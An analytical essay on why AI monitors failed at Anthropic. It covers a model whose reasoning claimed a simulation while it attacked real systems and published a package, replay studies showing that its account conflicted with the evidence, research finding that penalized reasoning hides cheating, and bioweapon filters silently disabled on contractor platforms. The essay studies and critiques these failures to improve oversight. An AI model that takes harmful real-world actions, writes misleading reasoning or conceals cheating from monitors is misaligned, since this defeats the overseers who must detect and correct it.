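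The live monitor probably did better because its task is simpler. It checks whether a model has reached the internet, which doesn't depend on what the model believes. However, Anthropic built this monitor after discovering the incidents and gives no detection rate for it, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct. Auto mode may have done poorly on the internal model for a reason similar to the one behind the offline monitor's failure. Auto mode's instructions permit ordinary capture-the-flag exercises, and this transcript looked much like one.

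The problem may persist with newer models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was fake. That was true in the simulation, but the same statement in a real setting could mislead a monitor again.

### Explanations are weak evidence

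Evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript contradicted the model's account. Researchers showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and clearly treated it as real in only about 1%.

The model's account also depended on when and how researchers asked. They replayed the run up to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this up to 88% of the time soon after settling on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described its answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

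Anthropic's staff initially made the same mistake as the monitor. Their July report stated that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September the company conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. In the July report, staff also took comfort from a single transcript in which the internal research model stopped its attack when it realized the target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off only about 5% of the time.

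Auditors have rules for evidence of this kind. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, they treat information from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than information only from inside it. They may ask managers for explanations, but they can't base an important conclusion on the answers alone. If a manager says a customer paid an old debt last week, for example, the auditor still looks for the payment on the bank statement. If two sources conflict, the auditor has to do the further work needed to resolve the conflict.

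The reasoning in an agent's transcript is like the manager's explanation, and the results returned by outside systems are like the bank statement. A monitor could first judge the actions and results alone, then read the reasoning, and send the transcript to a person if the reasoning pointed to a different conclusion. For Mythos 5, the 79% and 72% figures imply such a conflict in at least half the cases.

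This comparison holds even if the model wasn't lying, because an auditor who accepts a sincere but mistaken explanation still signs off on false accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, though tests of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic itself supplied some of the misleading evidence by stating in the prompt that there was no internet access.

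### Penalizing what a model writes

Developers who penalize this kind of reasoning during training may only make it harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training whenever a monitor detected signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer showed it.

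A developer who counted only the monitor's flags would have seen fewer of them and might have thought the model was behaving better. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic tries to avoid such training for the same reason, but has done it by accident. By spring 2026 it had found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on a model's reasoning, and it has since added technical safeguards. It doesn't say how large the fraction was, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust monitors that depend on these models' reasoning. Comparing what monitors flag with and without access to the reasoning would be a useful check here too, because a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning may still reveal them in its actions.

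### The contractor platforms

The safeguards can also be switched off without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that this had happened on the platforms where outside contractors test Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons blocked nothing on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no flagged conversation could reach a reviewer.

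An empty alert log can mean that nothing has happened or that the monitor is off. Anthropic could have told which, because some contractors were deliberately asking dangerous questions to find weaknesses in the models, and its own teams used the same infrastructure. A working monitor should have recorded alerts from this testing. The testers were in effect seeding the traffic with known problems, but nobody checked whether those problems set off an alert.

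Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read some of them.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| No such explanation | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

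Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts, so that group has no sampling error. The sample of 30 from the 378 red-teaming transcripts is much less informative. If one of the 378 had been real misuse, the sample had only an 8% chance of including it. If 34 had been, the sample would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The sample is good evidence that most of the 378 were really red teaming, but it can't rule out a single dangerous person.

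A dangerous person might well have been in that group. According to the Risk Report, somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. Having such a job explains why someone asked about biological weapons, but not what they did with the answers. At ten minutes each, staff could have read the other 348 transcripts in 58 hours, which seems little time for a question this serious. They would still have needed to check who the people were, because real and pretended red teaming can look identical in a transcript.

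Nor could reading flagged transcripts reveal what Sonnet 5 had missed. Staff could estimate that by planting disguised requests among the messages.

Anthropic rated the chemical and biological risk from its models as very low in February, but now rates the risk they posed then as low. It also thinks the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. This inference is sensible because the fault that removed the protection also left no evidence that the protection was missing.

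### What METR has been able to check

Outsiders helped Anthropic find several of these problems. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search, and preparing transcripts for METR revealed the gap in that search. An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had been using models beyond their assigned work, through an access route that had been open for several weeks.

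METR has agreed to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation.

METR has published a separate, much more limited review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. Such a review can find faults in a company's argument, but not incidents that the company left out or never knew about.

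The terms of METR's access have since improved. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers would get the same kind of access to internal systems as Anthropic employees. This access will be most useful if METR compiles its own list of test runs from network and computing records instead of starting with the transcripts Anthropic has already found.

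Casar complained that nobody outside Anthropic could test its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the first three incidents. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can now run a monitor on it. In July, Anthropic said it couldn't yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organizations affected. It could still accept monitors from outside researchers, run them on those transcripts, and publish the results.
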